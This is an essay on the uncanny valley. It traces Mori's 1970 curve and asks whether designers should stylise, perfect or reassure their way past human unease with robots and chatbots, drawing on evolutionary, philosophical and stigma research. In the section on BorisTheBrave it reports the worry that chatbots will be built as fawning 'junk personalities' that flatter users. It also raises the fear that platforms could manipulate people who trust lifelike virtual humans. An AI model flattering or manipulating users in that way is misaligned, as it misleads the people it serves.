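# Human unease toward humanlike machines and what is gained or lost when design removes it

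## What the unease is and how designers remove it

People often feel uneasy around a machine that looks, sounds or behaves almost like a person. Robot makers and animators have worked for decades to remove that feeling, and chatbot companies have more recently joined them. The best-known description of it is *The Uncanny Valley* (2012), the authorised English translation of an essay Masahiro Mori published in Japanese in 1970. Mori describes a prosthetic hand with wrinkles, veins, fingernails and even fingerprints. At a glance nobody could tell it from a real hand, although it was a little too pink. But someone who shakes it finds that the grip is limp and boneless, the skin is cold and the texture is wrong. They lose any warmth they felt towards the hand and find it eerie instead.

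### The curve

Mori, then a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, drew a graph to explain what had happened. The horizontal axis shows human likeness, or how closely a machine resembles a person. Mori meant looks and movement, though researchers now include voice and conversation. The vertical axis shows affinity, roughly the warmth or familiarity people feel. A factory robot, an arm with no face or legs, is near the origin because people feel almost nothing for it. A toy robot with a face, two arms and two legs is halfway up the line's first hill. The line rises to a peak, plunges below zero as the figure gets close to human, and then climbs to a second peak, which represents a healthy living person.

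The uncanny valley is the proposed dip in people's liking for a figure that is almost, but not quite, humanlike. The dip goes below zero, which means that people actively dislike the figure. They like a nearly perfect artificial hand less than a bolted metal arm that nobody mistook for a hand.

Movement makes the hills higher and the valley deeper. The lowest point on the curve is a corpse for still things and the walking dead for moving things. A factory robot that is switched off is just a greasy machine, in Mori's words, but if its gripper moves with the speed and acceleration of a human hand, people start to warm to it. A prosthetic hand near the bottom of the valley gets eerier when its fingers move. Mori also described a robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka that smiled using 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face. Its designer had found that the smile turned creepy at half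 speed.

Where a figure falls on Mori's graph also depends on who is viewing it and from where. A bunraku puppet, used in traditional Japanese theatre and about a metre tall, does not look very human up close. From a seat in the audience, its size no longer matters and its movements make it seem more human, so Mori put it on the far side of the valley.

Near the end of the essay, Mori asked why people have the eerie sensation. He offered no evidence and admitted that he had not considered the question deeply, but he wrote that he had "no doubt" that the sensation belonged to the instinct for self-preservation. In a footnote he added, also without evidence, that it probably protects people from dangers they can come close to, such as corpses and members of other species, and not from distant ones such as windstorms and floods.

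Yet a few paragraphs earlier he had told designers how to avoid causing the feeling. Because reaching the second peak is risky, he advised them to aim for the first by deliberately choosing nonhuman designs. His model was eyeglasses, which look nothing like eyeballs and which people find charming. He also liked a wooden hand made by a carver of Buddha statues. Its fingers bent at the joints, but it had no fingerprints and kept the colour of the wood, and he thought nobody would find it eerie.

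Mori's short essay therefore contains both halves of the later dispute. If the unease protects people, a designer who removes it may be removing a protection. Mori did not discuss this problem, and his own remedy mostly avoids it. The wooden hand causes no unease because nobody could mistake it for flesh, so nobody loses a warning they needed. The conflict is more serious when a designer aims for the second peak instead, or leaves the near-human figure as it is and tries to change how the audience reacts to it.

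Mori drew the curve in 1970 without any data, when no lifelike robots existed. He told Norri Kageki in *An Uncanny Mind* (2012) that the idea came from a childhood dislike of wax figures, which the new electronic prosthetic hands brought back. He called the valley advice to robot designers "rather than a scientific statement", and said that he still told them to stop at the first peak. He also doubted that brain-wave studies settled much, because they show that people feel eerie but not why. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson points out in *No Place for Robots* (2020) that the axes of his original graphs have no fixed intervals. Experiments have to establish how deep the dip is and what causes it.

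The English name is also slightly inaccurate. Mori wrote *bukimi no tani*, and "uncanny valley" dates from a 1978 book by the art critic Jasia Reichardt. *Bukimi* combines "bad" and "feeling", and Robertson prefers "valley of eerie feeling". The word "uncanny" led many writers to connect the essay with Sigmund Freud's theory of the uncanny, although Mori mentions neither Freud nor psychology. Robertson adds that the valley exists only for someone who finds something disconcerting, and that another person may feel nothing.

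### From bodies to minds

Researchers use "eeriness" to mean the specific uneasy feeling that uncanny valley studies try to measure, as distinct from plain dislike or fear. These feelings are easy to confuse. The Star's *Not ready for robots in homes?* (2026) reports that Rob Cochran, who heads the New York company Fauna Robotics, complained that most humanoid robots were big and heavy enough to be dangerous if they fell on someone. That is a good reason for fear, but it has nothing to do with eeriness, since heavy furniture poses the same danger.

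Stein and MacDorman, in *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits*, describe an "uncanny valley of mind", the unease caused by a machine that seems to think or feel too much like a person, whatever it looks like. They argue that even a chatbot can cause it, although on Mori's account a chatbot should be safe because it has no body to look or feel wrong. The impression that a computer feels something, or empathises with its user, may be unpleasant even if the computer has no emotions. They argue that people regard thought, empathy and creativity as what makes humans special, so a machine that displays them threatens that status.

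Mori's valley has a far side, so a hand that was right in every detail would no longer cause unease. In the uncanny valley of mind, the machine is unsettling because it is too good, and it is not obvious that improving it further would help. The impression of a mind also has a different source. *Noosemia* (2025), a paper on how people attribute intentions to generative AI, traces it to fluent, responsive dialogue and to the user's difficulty in explaining how the system produces that dialogue. The paper is about this attribution rather than unease, though, and someone who senses a mind in a chatbot may be delighted.

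### Stylising, perfecting and reassuring

Designers have three ways of removing the feeling, and they leave people in quite different positions.

Stylising, which Mori recommended, means making a machine plainly nonhuman but appealing. It has become the usual choice for robots. Stein and MacDorman credit the uncanny valley with turning designers towards simplified faces and exaggerated childlike features, and Schmitz (2026), in *Uncanny Valley*, reports that humanoid robots seldom get human faces even where the technology would allow more. For example, in October 2026 the New York company Tuesday Labs introduced Voxel, a household robot about as high as a kitchen counter, with a colourful plastic shell, box-shaped body parts, LED eyes and simple grippers. A former Pixar character designer worked on it. The founder, Rosalind Shinkle, told Eberhardt (2026), in *Tuesday Labs debuts "droid butler"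 Voxel*, that the company wanted to stay far from the uncanny valley and to signal "a droid butler, not a human butler". Her rule was that every element should sit at about the same point between human and toaster. This helps avoid perceptual mismatch, a conflict between features of one figure, such as lifelike skin with artificial eyes.

A stylised robot looks less human but keeps much of its charm and can still be sociable. Fauna's small humanoid Sprout has a rectangular head and moving eyebrows like windscreen wipers. *Fauna Sprout* (Fauna Robotics team, 2026) describes its character-like appearance as central to its purpose of interaction that relies on social connection.

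Perfecting means correcting flaws until the machine passes for a person. The voice company Sesame had this aim for the speech model it presented in *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice* (Iribe and Kumar, 2025). The company paid eighty listeners to compare pairs of clips, one generated and one recorded by a human speaker. When listeners heard the clips alone and chose the one that felt more like human speech, they had no clear preference. When they first heard the preceding 90 seconds of conversation and chose the more appropriate continuation, they consistently favoured the recording. The generated voice sounded as human as the recording but fit the conversation less well. Iribe, a co-founder, said at the time that the technology was still "firmly in the valley", according to TechSpot, which also noted that breaths, chuckles and self-corrections made the speech more realistic.

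Sesame has since worked on timing. In May 2026 it released an iPhone preview of what Jiang, in *Voice your curiosity*, calls lifelike conversation partners. They search the web while they talk and change direction mid-sentence when results arrive, because a long pause feels unnatural.

Bodies are harder to perfect than voices. Chang (2026) reports in *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China* that UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, launched the U1 companion robot in mid-2026. It has silicone skin and 88 motorised joints, makes eye contact, and sells from 119,800 yuan (about US$17,650). Ulanoff (2026), in *UBTech just introduced its first full-size Ultra-Bionic humanoid robot*, found it an imperfect mixture of cool and creepy.

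Reassuring means removing unease through warmth, familiarity or framing, without changing how humanlike the machine is. Microsoft did something like this in October 2025 when it gave its assistant Copilot an optional face called Mico, a floating cartoon blob that listens, reacts and changes colour as the user talks. The Star's *Microsoft hopes Mico succeeds where Clippy failed* (2025) describes Mico as part of a wider effort to give chatbots personality. Engadget's *Mico is Microsoft's Clippy for the AI age* quotes Microsoft calling it "expressive" and "warm". According to Psyop's *Copilot*, the design studio that worked on Mico wanted a presence that could build trust and turn Copilot from an assistant into a companion.

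Mico is a mixed case. Its face is a stylised, friendly blob, but a chatbot's human likeness lies in its conversation, which the face does not make less humanlike. Reassurance can also fail. Foley (2026), in *The Tesla Optimus's new rival is better dressed*, gave a new humanoid called Northstar credit for its clothes but still would not feel "at ease" with it at home.

The important difference is whether people can still tell that they are dealing with a machine. People are comfortable with Voxel and can see that it is one. A perfected voice makes listeners comfortable by removing the cues that would have told them what was speaking, so they have to find out some other way. Sesame's customers know because they installed an app, and Sesame's *Getting started* tells them that its assistants use large language models and sometimes make things up. A stranger who heard a voice of the same quality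 on the telephone would have neither the app nor the guide to tell them.

Perfecting can also work for a while and then stop, because a better copy only delays the discovery that it isn't human. Robertson recounts an experiment by the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro and colleagues in which people needed two seconds to notice that a slightly moving android was not human. Ishiguro's group concluded that very brief encounters could avoid the valley altogether. Robertson concluded instead that the eerie moment itself lasts only a second or two.

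Reassurance changes how people respond to a machine without changing the evidence about what it is. A Copilot user can tell that it is software just as easily with Mico as without. Whether the new response is an improvement depends on whether the earlier one was justified. Calming someone who is nervous about a reliable assistant helps them, but if the assistant is often wrong, the nervousness may have been useful.

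### What the feeling might be a sign of

People who call the unease a warning can mean different things. It might signal that the thing is not a person, which fits the handshake, where the hand seemed real until someone gripped it. It might signal that the thing could harm or deceive, which is closer to Mori's footnote about corpses and other species. Or it might signal that it is unclear what kind of mind the thing has, if any. As Robertson recounts, the German psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch wrote in 1906 about doubt over whether an apparently living being is really alive, or whether a lifeless object might be animate. The uncanny valley of mind seems related to that doubt.

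Settling one of these need not settle the others. A telephone swindler and the wearer of a prosthetic hand are both people, but only the swindler is dangerous, and the wearer has their own interests in how the hand looks. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for an hour knows that it is software, so an alarm for nonhumans would add no information, but they may still wonder whether anything in it understands them. Voxel's boxy body makes it immediately clear that the robot is not a person, but not who is in control. For now, it does its chores partly through teleoperation, with a human steering it remotely.

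Evidence about one of these signals therefore does not apply to the others. Finding that most eerie faces are computer-made would not settle whether the people behind them meant harm. It also would not help anyone decide whether a chatbot has moral status, meaning whether and how much its interests count for their own sake.

There are three views of what people gain and lose when design removes the unease. On the warning view, unease usefully prompts people to check who or what they are dealing with, so designers should be slow to remove it. On the error view, unease is a perceptual error that gets in the way of useful machines and can hurt innocent people, so designers should remove it. On the matching view, people's reactions should fit what the machine really is, so neither comfort nor unease is right in general.

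## The case for keeping the unease as a warning

The warning view is at its strongest as an argument with four premises:

1. The unease responds to something real about the machine.
2. It arrives before deliberate thought, so people feel it even when they had no plan to check anything.
3. A false alarm costs little, while a missed threat can cost a great deal.
4. The companies that profit from removing the unease do not pay for the threats that people then miss.

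If all four are true, designers should be slow to remove the unease, and anyone who does should first show that something else will warn people in its place. The argument could hold even if the unease were usually wrong, so it is harder to refute than it looks.

The easiest part of this case to defend is that the unease responds to something real. The hand in Mori's essay really was cold and limp. IEEE Spectrum's *Who's Afraid of the Uncanny Valley?* accuses developers of using the valley as an excuse. When people dislike a realistic character, its makers can blame a quirk of human psychology and ignore the possibility that the character behaved badly. The article recommends treating bad impressions as feedback. Karl MacDorman, who co-translated Mori's essay, describes a similar use of the feeling in a quote in Hurt's *The Creepy Feeling in the Uncanny Valley*. He says researchers who build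 a model of human interaction into an android soon find out if the model is wrong, because the android is uncanny.

In both cases, though, people are noticing a departure from normal human behaviour, which is not necessarily dangerous. A developer could accept all of this and use the feedback to perfect the machine.

### The smoke detector

The premise about the relative harm of false alarms and missed threats comes from evolutionary medicine. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) explains why the body's defences, such as pain, coughing and anxiety, often go off when they aren't needed. A smoke detector that goes off at burnt toast is annoying, but one that never did might also miss a fire.

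Nesse gives the example of a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and a lion attack is the equivalent of losing 10,000. If running always works, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is greater than 100 divided by 10,000, or 1 in 100. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 escapes are from nothing, even though the alarm is working properly. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls that he could not at first believe his own calculations.

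The speed of the alarm matters for the same reason. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* retells another of Nesse's examples, in which an impala hears a sound too loud for a mouse but not clearly a lion's. The impala may not have time to investigate, so it is better off preparing to run before it knows what made the sound.

*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) applies similar reasoning to beliefs, under the name error management theory. It describes a world with nine sticks for every snake, where mistaking a stick for a snake wastes some effort. If mistaking a snake for a stick is equally bad, it is best to be slow to conclude that a shape is a snake. If it is ten times as bad, the best policy tips towards seeing snakes. If it is fifty times as bad, it is best to jump even at a shape that any given stick is more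 than five times as likely to have as any given snake.

The bias can also run the other way. In another of their examples, a woman judges whether a man will stay to help raise a child. If wrongly trusting him would harm her far more than wrongly doubting him, her best policy is to doubt even fairly good evidence of commitment. The theory therefore favours the less harmful error, and it supports being easily alarmed by near-human machines only if false alarms do little harm. A shudder at a mannequin does almost none. It does more when it puts someone off a useful machine, or when it is a reaction to a person.

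Nesse's reasoning is also partly reassuring for designers. Because most alarms are false, doctors can often relieve anxiety or a cough with drugs without doing harm. *Evolutionary psychiatry* adds that modern surroundings are much less dangerous than ancestral ones, which makes needless alarms more common. But Nesse warns of occasional drastic exceptions, such as patients who get pneumonia because too much medicine stopped them coughing after surgery. In *Fear and Fitness*, Marks and Nesse (1994) thought a drug that abolished all defensive anxiety could do harm as well as good.

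A doctor who suppresses a cough treats one patient and has to answer for the result, but a company that profits from perfecting a synthetic voice may affect everyone who hears one. If a swindler gets hold of something similar, the victim bears the loss. The Japan Times (2022) reported that some researchers also feared platform providers would find it easier to manipulate people once they trust virtual humans they cannot tell from real ones. On that account, creepiness could be "a kind of self-defense mechanism".

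Two features of the lion example do not carry over easily to machines. Nesse assumes that running away works, but unease about a voice on the telephone protects people only if the listener does something useful, such as hanging up and ringing back on a known number. Natural selection can also shape a response only to dangers that recur over many generations, and lifelike machines are too new for that. If the feeling protects people from synthetic callers, that protection is a lucky by-product of something older.

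The unease may not have begun as a defence. Hurt describes a paper in which MacDorman and the psychologist Alexander Diel sorted the proposed explanations of the uncanny valley into nine categories. Threat avoidance is only one of them, and MacDorman leans towards perceptual mismatch. Evolutionary reasoning cannot establish how many fakes set off the feeling or how many harmless things also do, so those questions need experiments.

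### Creepiness as a response to ambiguity

An evolutionary account based on uncertain threats suits near-human machines better than one based on predators such as lions. McAndrew and Koehnke (2016), in *On the nature of creepiness*, point out that most people would find a mugger with a gun terrifying but not creepy, because he is clearly a threat. They propose that people feel creeped out when they cannot tell whether there is anything to fear, or what kind of threat it might be. Running away from an odd stranger who has done nothing wrong would be rude, but staying might be dangerous, so people freeze. The unpleasant feeling could be useful if it keeps them alert until they know more.

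McAndrew and Koehnke tested this with an online survey of 1,341 people. Respondents imagined that a trusted friend had just met someone "creepy", and rated how likely that person was to have each of 44 traits and behaviours. They also rated the creepiness of 21 occupations and agreed or disagreed with statements about creepy people. About 95% thought a creepy person was more likely to be a man. Clowns were rated the creepiest occupation, followed by taxidermists, sex shop owners and funeral directors. Respondents strongly agreed (4.33 out of 5 on average) that they were uncomfortable because they could not predict what a creepy person would do, but they did not generally assume that creepy people had bad intentions.

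The results fit the theory, but the survey recorded only what people believe about creepy strangers, not whether such strangers are dangerous. Shared stereotypes might produce much the same answers. None of the questions was about machines, and the respondents were volunteers, about three-quarters of them women, recruited through Facebook, campus emails and a psychology website.

Still, if creepiness comes from doubt, it should fade once the doubt is gone, even if the truth is bad news. Someone who learns that a strange voice belongs to a fraudulent bot has reason to be angry or afraid, but no longer has much reason to feel creeped out. The unease would then be a warning of uncertainty, and it could stop while the danger remained.

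### "An Uncanny Moat"

In *An Uncanny Moat* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger BorisTheBrave takes the argument beyond fraud. He believes that society depends on a clear divide between humans and nonhumans, and that chatbots threaten that divide.

One risk is that people will lose their connection with each other. Users do not tolerate character flaws in a tool, so companies competing for popularity will probably remove disagreement, independent thought and quirks of personality. BorisTheBrave compares the result to junk food. Food scientists can make food extremely tasty but often less healthy, and chatbot makers may similarly produce "junk personalities" that fawn on their users. People who spend more of their lives with these chatbots would lose the skill and patience needed to deal with real people. He thinks anonymous, short-form online communication has already damaged public debate in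 a similar way.

The other fear is that people will judge AI too favourably. The more they treat chatbots as persons, the harder it will be to assess impartially whether the systems understand or feel anything, and to make laws about them. BorisTheBrave mentions ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that impressed many users, and Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who came to believe that one of the company's language models was sentient. Lemoine asked the model about sentience and rights, got sensible answers and gave it the benefit of the doubt.

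BorisTheBrave proposes that people keep building intelligent machines as agents and aides, but make them "impossible to confuse with a real person". He cites animation studios as a precedent. They can now create photorealistic people and sometimes use them to replace actors in critical shots, but they usually stylise fully animated films because that serves the story better. Similarly, a chatbot could talk like a fusty butler, or a spoken assistant could have an obviously robotic voice. He thinks a handful of popular products would be enough, because his concern is how people generally picture AI.

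He also expected little resistance from AI companies, because they want reliable, compliant products and because "human-like" would eventually become bad branding. That prediction now looks wrong. Sesame advertises its attempt to cross the uncanny valley of voice, and UBTech sells a companion robot with silicone skin.

A more basic problem with the plan is that people can recognise a machine and still attribute a mind to it. Lemoine knew he was talking to software, and ELIZA's users typed to a program with no face or voice. A chatbot that talks like a butler can also flatter its user as much as any other. The proposal would most help people who might mistake a machine for a person, but BorisTheBrave says in a footnote that it would not fix spam and scams, where that mistake matters a lot. Replying to a critical comment, he called it a short-term fix that did not look ahead to AIs that might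 count as members of society.

Despite its title, the essay gives a reason to object to perfecting a machine's human likeness, but no reason to want machines that make people uncomfortable. BorisTheBrave offers C-3PO, the *Star Wars* robot, as a model, and C-3PO is not eerie. The essay proposes stopping on the near side of the valley, as Mori recommended. A designer who did this would remove the discomfort entirely while leaving people able to tell what they were dealing with.

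### Defending the discomfort itself

A few philosophers want designers to keep the unease. *The Moral Uncanny Valley*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, extends Mori's idea from looks to conduct. It proposes that people also feel uneasy when an artificial agent behaves somewhat like a moral human being, but not quite enough. Mori's advice would be to make such agents less humanlike. The paper instead recommends "discomfort by design", on the grounds that people who are too comfortable around machines make moral mistakes, such as holding a machine responsible for what it does or treating it as having moral status when neither is appropriate.

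This is a real defence of the feeling, because the discomfort is meant to do something that a recognisable design might not. Lemoine would have benefited from some discomfort. But discomfort only leads people to credit a machine with less. That might stop them from crediting it with too much, but it would make things worse if the machine deserved more consideration than it was getting.

Shelley Park values the unease for another reason. According to Carrier's review of her paper *Uncomfortably Close to Human*, she thinks that robots built to care for people are unnerving partly because they recall the treatment of slaves and servants, whose job included appearing happy. On this view the unease is a warning about the robot's owner, and she would rather see people change in response to it than see engineers make the robots less unnerving.

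Park's main example is *Humans*, a television series about household robots. Carrier accepts that viewers can learn something from their discomfort, but doubts that all of it is the kind Mori described. Viewers sympathise with the robot Anita and recoil from the people who use her. Their reaction seems closer to ordinary moral disgust at slavery, and Carrier notes that *Blade Runner* provokes the same disgust with artificial people who look and act fully human.

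### Kass and Nussbaum on repugnance

Philosophers had already argued over whether a gut reaction can carry moral knowledge. Kass (1998) wrote about human cloning in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, an essay first published in 1997, soon after the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, was announced. Many people found the prospect revolting but could not say why. Kass granted that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he thought that in crucial cases repugnance was "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason could not fully put into words.

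He supported this with examples such as incest, cannibalism and the mutilation of corpses. Hardly anyone can give an argument as strong as their horror at these things, but nobody takes the horror less seriously for that. He concluded that the burden of argument falls on those who would dismiss a widespread repugnance as timidity or superstition. He also argued that cloning would confuse a child's identity and turn procreation into manufacture.

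Defenders of unease about machines could borrow this burden of proof. *The Paradox of Conservative Bioethics*, in The New Atlantis, describes taboos as guards on the border between the human and the beasts or gods. That description might also be familiar to them, since BorisTheBrave wants to defend a border too. But Kass insisted that cloning repelled people because it violated things they rightly held dear, not because it was strange or new, and that claim is much harder to make about the unease a wax figure causes.

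Nussbaum (2004) replied to Kass in *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, a chapter of her book *Hiding from Humanity*. She noted that most of his examples involve harm to someone who has not consented, so disgust isn't needed to explain why they are wrong. She then asked about other targets of widespread disgust, including Jews, mixed-race couples, the novels of James Joyce, and people with disabilities who appear in public. If Kass says that disgust was a good guide in all these cases, his position is monstrous. If he says that it was sometimes a bad guide, he needs a way to tell when to trust it, and he never provides one.

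Nussbaum thinks that emotions such as anger are reasonable or unreasonable depending on the case. She distrusts disgust in general because it contains a fear of contamination that people project onto vulnerable groups. She also cites research by the psychologist Paul Rozin showing that disgust has little to do with danger. People will eat a poisonous mushroom once the poison is removed, but they still refuse a sterilised cockroach.

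This may count less against unease about machines, because eeriness is not disgust. McAndrew and Koehnke distinguish creepiness from disgust because a disgusted person has already reached a conclusion. If creepiness does fade when a person's doubt is resolved, it is also more responsive to facts than Rozin's cockroach test suggests disgust is.

Nussbaum's historical point is more damaging, and McAndrew and Koehnke's own survey supports it. Respondents thought a creepy person was likely to have a mental illness, with an average rating of 3.45 out of 5. They also associated creepiness with bulging eyes, very pale skin and long fingers. None of these is evidence of bad intentions, and people cannot do much about most of them. If a society taught its members to trust this feeling, the people who set it off would suffer for the false alarms.

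### A reason to look closer

Much of the case still holds if unease is treated only as a reason to look closer. In *Reasons reflection and repugnance*, McConnell and Kennett argue, in discussing Kass, that repugnance may alert people to a need for caution but lacks the authority "to end the conversation". They think an intuition has authority only if the person has trained it through long reflection. *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and the Wisdom of Reflecting on Repugnance* adds that intuitions are subject to biases, so people who refuse to examine their intuitions cannot expect others to rely on them.

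This fits error management theory. McKay and Efferson separate biased behaviour from biased belief. A hiker can step round a stick in case it is a snake, while thinking that it is almost certainly a stick. Similarly, someone can ring a relative back on a known number without believing that the first caller was a fake. This caution takes little effort, protects against deception, and does not require a low opinion of anyone.

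It also answers part of Nussbaum's objection. If unease leads only to a question, an innocent person who causes it has to answer it but can then carry on. That is far better than being shunned, though it is still a burden for someone with an unusual voice who has to prove several times a week that they are human.

Looking closer also takes time, and the impala's alarm was valuable because it worked before the animal understood the situation. This delay probably matters less with machines, since a person who doubts a chatbot's answer or a voice on the telephone usually has a minute to check. The unease may still be what prompts them to check.

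The case for keeping the unease is weakest on how people respond to it. McAndrew and Koehnke describe a creeped-out person as alert but frozen, too polite to leave and too uneasy to relax. Someone in that state may check nothing, or may avoid the machine afterwards. Avoidance would protect them from a dishonest machine but also keep them from an honest one, and they would never learn which it was.

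## The case for designing the unease away

Someone who avoids an honest machine because it makes them uneasy loses any benefit they would have gotten from it. On the view that the unease is an error, this loss is its main effect, and designers should remove the unease as readily as they would fix a confusing menu.

Karl MacDorman finds uncanniness useful as feedback in the laboratory, but in Communications of the ACM's *Crossing the Uncanny Valley*, he says that the valley has "slowed progress" by becoming a dogma that keeps designers from trying highly humanlike robots. He has worked in Japan, where robots sometimes help care for an ageing population, and the article reports that government agencies hesitate to fund projects that come too close to the valley. Some of this delay, though, comes from designers' and funders' fear of the valley rather than from unease that users have felt.

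The same article quotes Conor McGinn, who runs a company that makes hospital cleaning robots, on why human likeness can be useful. People who see a robot as humanlike interpret its behaviour using the social cues they use with each other, so a designer can use those cues to make the robot easier to understand. His example is a robot receptionist whose face shows approaching visitors that it has recognised them. The expression might sometimes be eerie, but visitors who see it know they can start talking.

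People who hold the error view also argue that the unease is a response to the wrong thing. *Eroding the uncanny valley* (Barratt, 2021) describes a 2011 experiment led by Wade Mitchell in which 48 students watched videos of a robot and a man reciting neutral phrases, each with either a human or a synthetic voice. The students found the robot eerier with the human voice and the man eerier with the synthetic one. They were reacting to the mismatch between appearance and voice, not to what either figure said or intended, so an engineer could make an unreliable robot less eerie just by changing its voice.

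Familiarity may have a similar effect. Alexander Diel, who studies the uncanny valley, told Communications of the ACM that people will probably get used to very lifelike robots once they are common. If he is right, the alarm will fade whether or not the robots become safer.

### Liking a robot and doing better with it

If comfortable design helps people, they should both like a pleasant machine more and get more done with it. Becker, Ahrens and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Robots with Attitudes*. Sixty-three people played a drawing game with a humanoid robot that acted as an art teacher. In each of 12 rounds, they had 30 seconds to sketch an object while the robot tried to guess what it was. A large language model gave the robot either an agreeable or a snarky personality. The agreeable robot was encouraging and gave a thumbs-up after a correct guess, while the snarky robot put its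 hand to its face after a wrong one.

People liked the agreeable robot far more, rating it 3.8 on average against 2.48 for the other. But they guessed correctly about as often with either robot (6.6 times against 6.39), and chance could easily explain the difference (p = .522). The two groups also did not differ reliably in motivation or in how long they spent with the robot.

The paper's abstract nevertheless suggests that an agreeable robot can improve performance, because participants who rated the robot as more agreeable tended to score higher, whichever version they had met. But the score was the number of drawings the robot guessed correctly, so people may have liked the robot more because it guessed well.

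The experiment is also only indirect evidence about eeriness, because rudeness is not eeriness and both versions of the robot had the same body. Still, it shows that people can like a robot much more while results stay the same. To support the usability case for care robots, a trial would need to measure patients' health or independence as well as their opinion of the robot.

Research on customer service has a similar gap. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier findings that humanlike language in chatbots can strengthen users' emotional connection and their intention to buy. A stronger intention to buy benefits the seller but may not benefit the customer. The paper also cites evidence that too much human likeness can distract users and make them feel less in control.

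Users also differ in which machines they find comfortable. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies which found that autistic people preferred robots and chatbots that were not humanlike, although human likeness may make other users more satisfied. A designer who adds an expressive face to put most people at ease may make the machine worse for some of the people it was supposed to help.

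### People who set off the same reaction

Fairness is a better argument than usability for treating the unease as an error, because people can provoke unease similar to that provoked by machines, as when someone wears a prosthetic hand like the one Mori described.

One explanation for such reactions is the behavioural immune system, a proposed set of feelings and habits that help people avoid infection by keeping away from anyone who might carry it. Park, Faulkner and Schaller (2003), in *Evolved Disease-Avoidance Processes and Contemporary Anti-Social Behavior*, set out how it could produce prejudice:

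1. Many contagious diseases have visible signs, such as sores, discoloured skin or unusual movements, so people who avoided anyone with these signs would have caught fewer diseases.
2. Early humans knew nothing about germs and had no good way to tell a symptom from a harmless difference.
3. Avoiding a healthy person cost them little, while approaching an infectious one could kill them.
4. Natural selection would therefore have favoured a reaction to almost any unusual body, including one injured in an accident.

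This reasoning applies Nesse's smoke detector principle to people, and it includes only the harms to the person who feels the alarm. It leaves out the harms to the healthy person, who may set off the same false alarm in strangers every day.

People may also hide that they are avoiding someone. Park and colleagues recount a 1979 experiment in which participants chose to watch a film beside either a person with a visible disability or a person without one. Most sat beside the disabled person when they had no excuse not to, but a large majority sat elsewhere when they could pass off their choice as a preference for a different film.

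Park and colleagues then tested whether concern about disease makes the reaction stronger. Among 101 students, those who felt more vulnerable to disease were less likely to have friends or acquaintances with disabilities (r = −.26). The correlation is modest, and the causation could run the other way, since knowing disabled people might make someone less anxious about illness.

In a second study, students read news about either contagious diseases or other health topics. They then sorted words and photographs in a test that uses reaction times to measure how closely people associate disability with disease. The researchers had told them that none of the disabled people in the photographs had a contagious condition. Among 29 students of European heritage, those who had read about contagion showed a stronger association, with a reaction-time gap of 462 milliseconds compared with 300 for the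 others. Among 45 students of East Asian heritage, the news made no such difference.

These were small samples, and a much larger study has since cast doubt on part of the theory. Van Leeuwen, Jaeger and colleagues (2025), in *The smoke-detector principle of pathogen avoidance*, showed 1,450 Americans photographs of 14 faces. Half the photographs had been taken about two hours after an injection that briefly made the person ill. Participants judged who was contagious, which showed how readily each participant judged healthy people to be contagious. They then answered questions about their attitudes to obese people, elderly people, people with a missing limb and people with a facial birthmark.

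Participants who saw sickness more readily were more prejudiced against only one of the four groups, people with a facial birthmark. That link disappeared when the researchers accounted for how readily participants judged strangers to be criminals, a sign of general suspicion. These results count against the idea that an oversensitive disease alarm causes the prejudices, but comparing individuals could miss a bias that everyone shares to about the same degree.

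The fairness argument requires only that people have these reactions, not that this theory explains them, and there is separate evidence that they do. *Disease-avoidance processes and stigmatization* reports experiments in which people felt particular discomfort at the thought of physical contact with someone who had an amputated leg. This resembles the discomfort in Mori's handshake example, but here it is directed at a person.

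### First impressions of autistic people

Unusual behaviour can have the same effect as an unusual body. In the first of three studies in *Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism* (Sasson, Faso and colleagues, 2017), 214 students rated 40 adults, half of them autistic, from ten seconds of a mock audition for a reality show. Nobody mentioned autism to the students. Some watched the video with or without sound, and others heard the audio, saw a still image or read a transcript.

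On a scale from 0 to 3, the students rated the autistic adults 1.46 on average and the others 1.76. They found the autistic adults much more awkward and were less willing to talk to them or spend free time with them. The difference appeared in every format except the transcript, so the students were reacting to how the autistic adults looked and sounded rather than what they said. In another of the studies, students' ratings did not improve after they saw ten photographs of the same person.

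The students wanted to keep their distance from the autistic adults but did not rate them as less trustworthy or less intelligent. This is a difficulty for the warning view, because it suggests that people can recoil from an unusual manner without suspecting deceit.

Children react in similar ways. *Seeing it in others versus doing it yourself* describes research in which non-autistic children aged six to nine were less keen to play with or befriend autistic children. These younger judges also showed this difference when they had only transcripts.

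None of these experiments measured eeriness, and finding someone awkward is not the same as finding them uncanny. But people who build machines describe the two in similar language. Rizvi and colleagues interviewed 16 American researchers, designers and engineers who work on robots, chatbots and other humanlike systems. The flaw they reported most often was seeming "uncanny". One interviewee called text-only communication too robotic, and another thought monotonous advice made a chatbot seem less human. People often make the same complaints about autistic people, many of whom prefer to communicate in writing.

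Rizvi and colleagues conclude that a designer who perfects a machine has to decide what a normal human is like, and if the answer is always someone warm, expressive and fluent, the machine may reinforce a standard that some humans fail to meet. Most of the interviewees had not considered this effect. The conclusion should also worry people who hold the error view, because it means that removing unease from machines does not automatically make life easier for people who cause unease in others.

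### People mistaken for machines

As machines become more humanlike, people have started to suspect each other of being machines. Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI* excerpts a 2025 Bloomberg report about Jessica Lindsey, a call-centre agent for the outsourcing company Concentrix. Some callers ask her whether she is an AI, while others shout for a representative. Callers have often gone through an automated system before they reach her, and they get angrier when she starts reading from an approved script. Landymore's *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI* includes a worker's account of callers who yell and hang up.

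Frustration probably explains more of this than eeriness does. Still, this is a practical test of the idea that unease should lead only to a question. Some callers do ask, and Lindsey can answer them, but others have already made up their minds.

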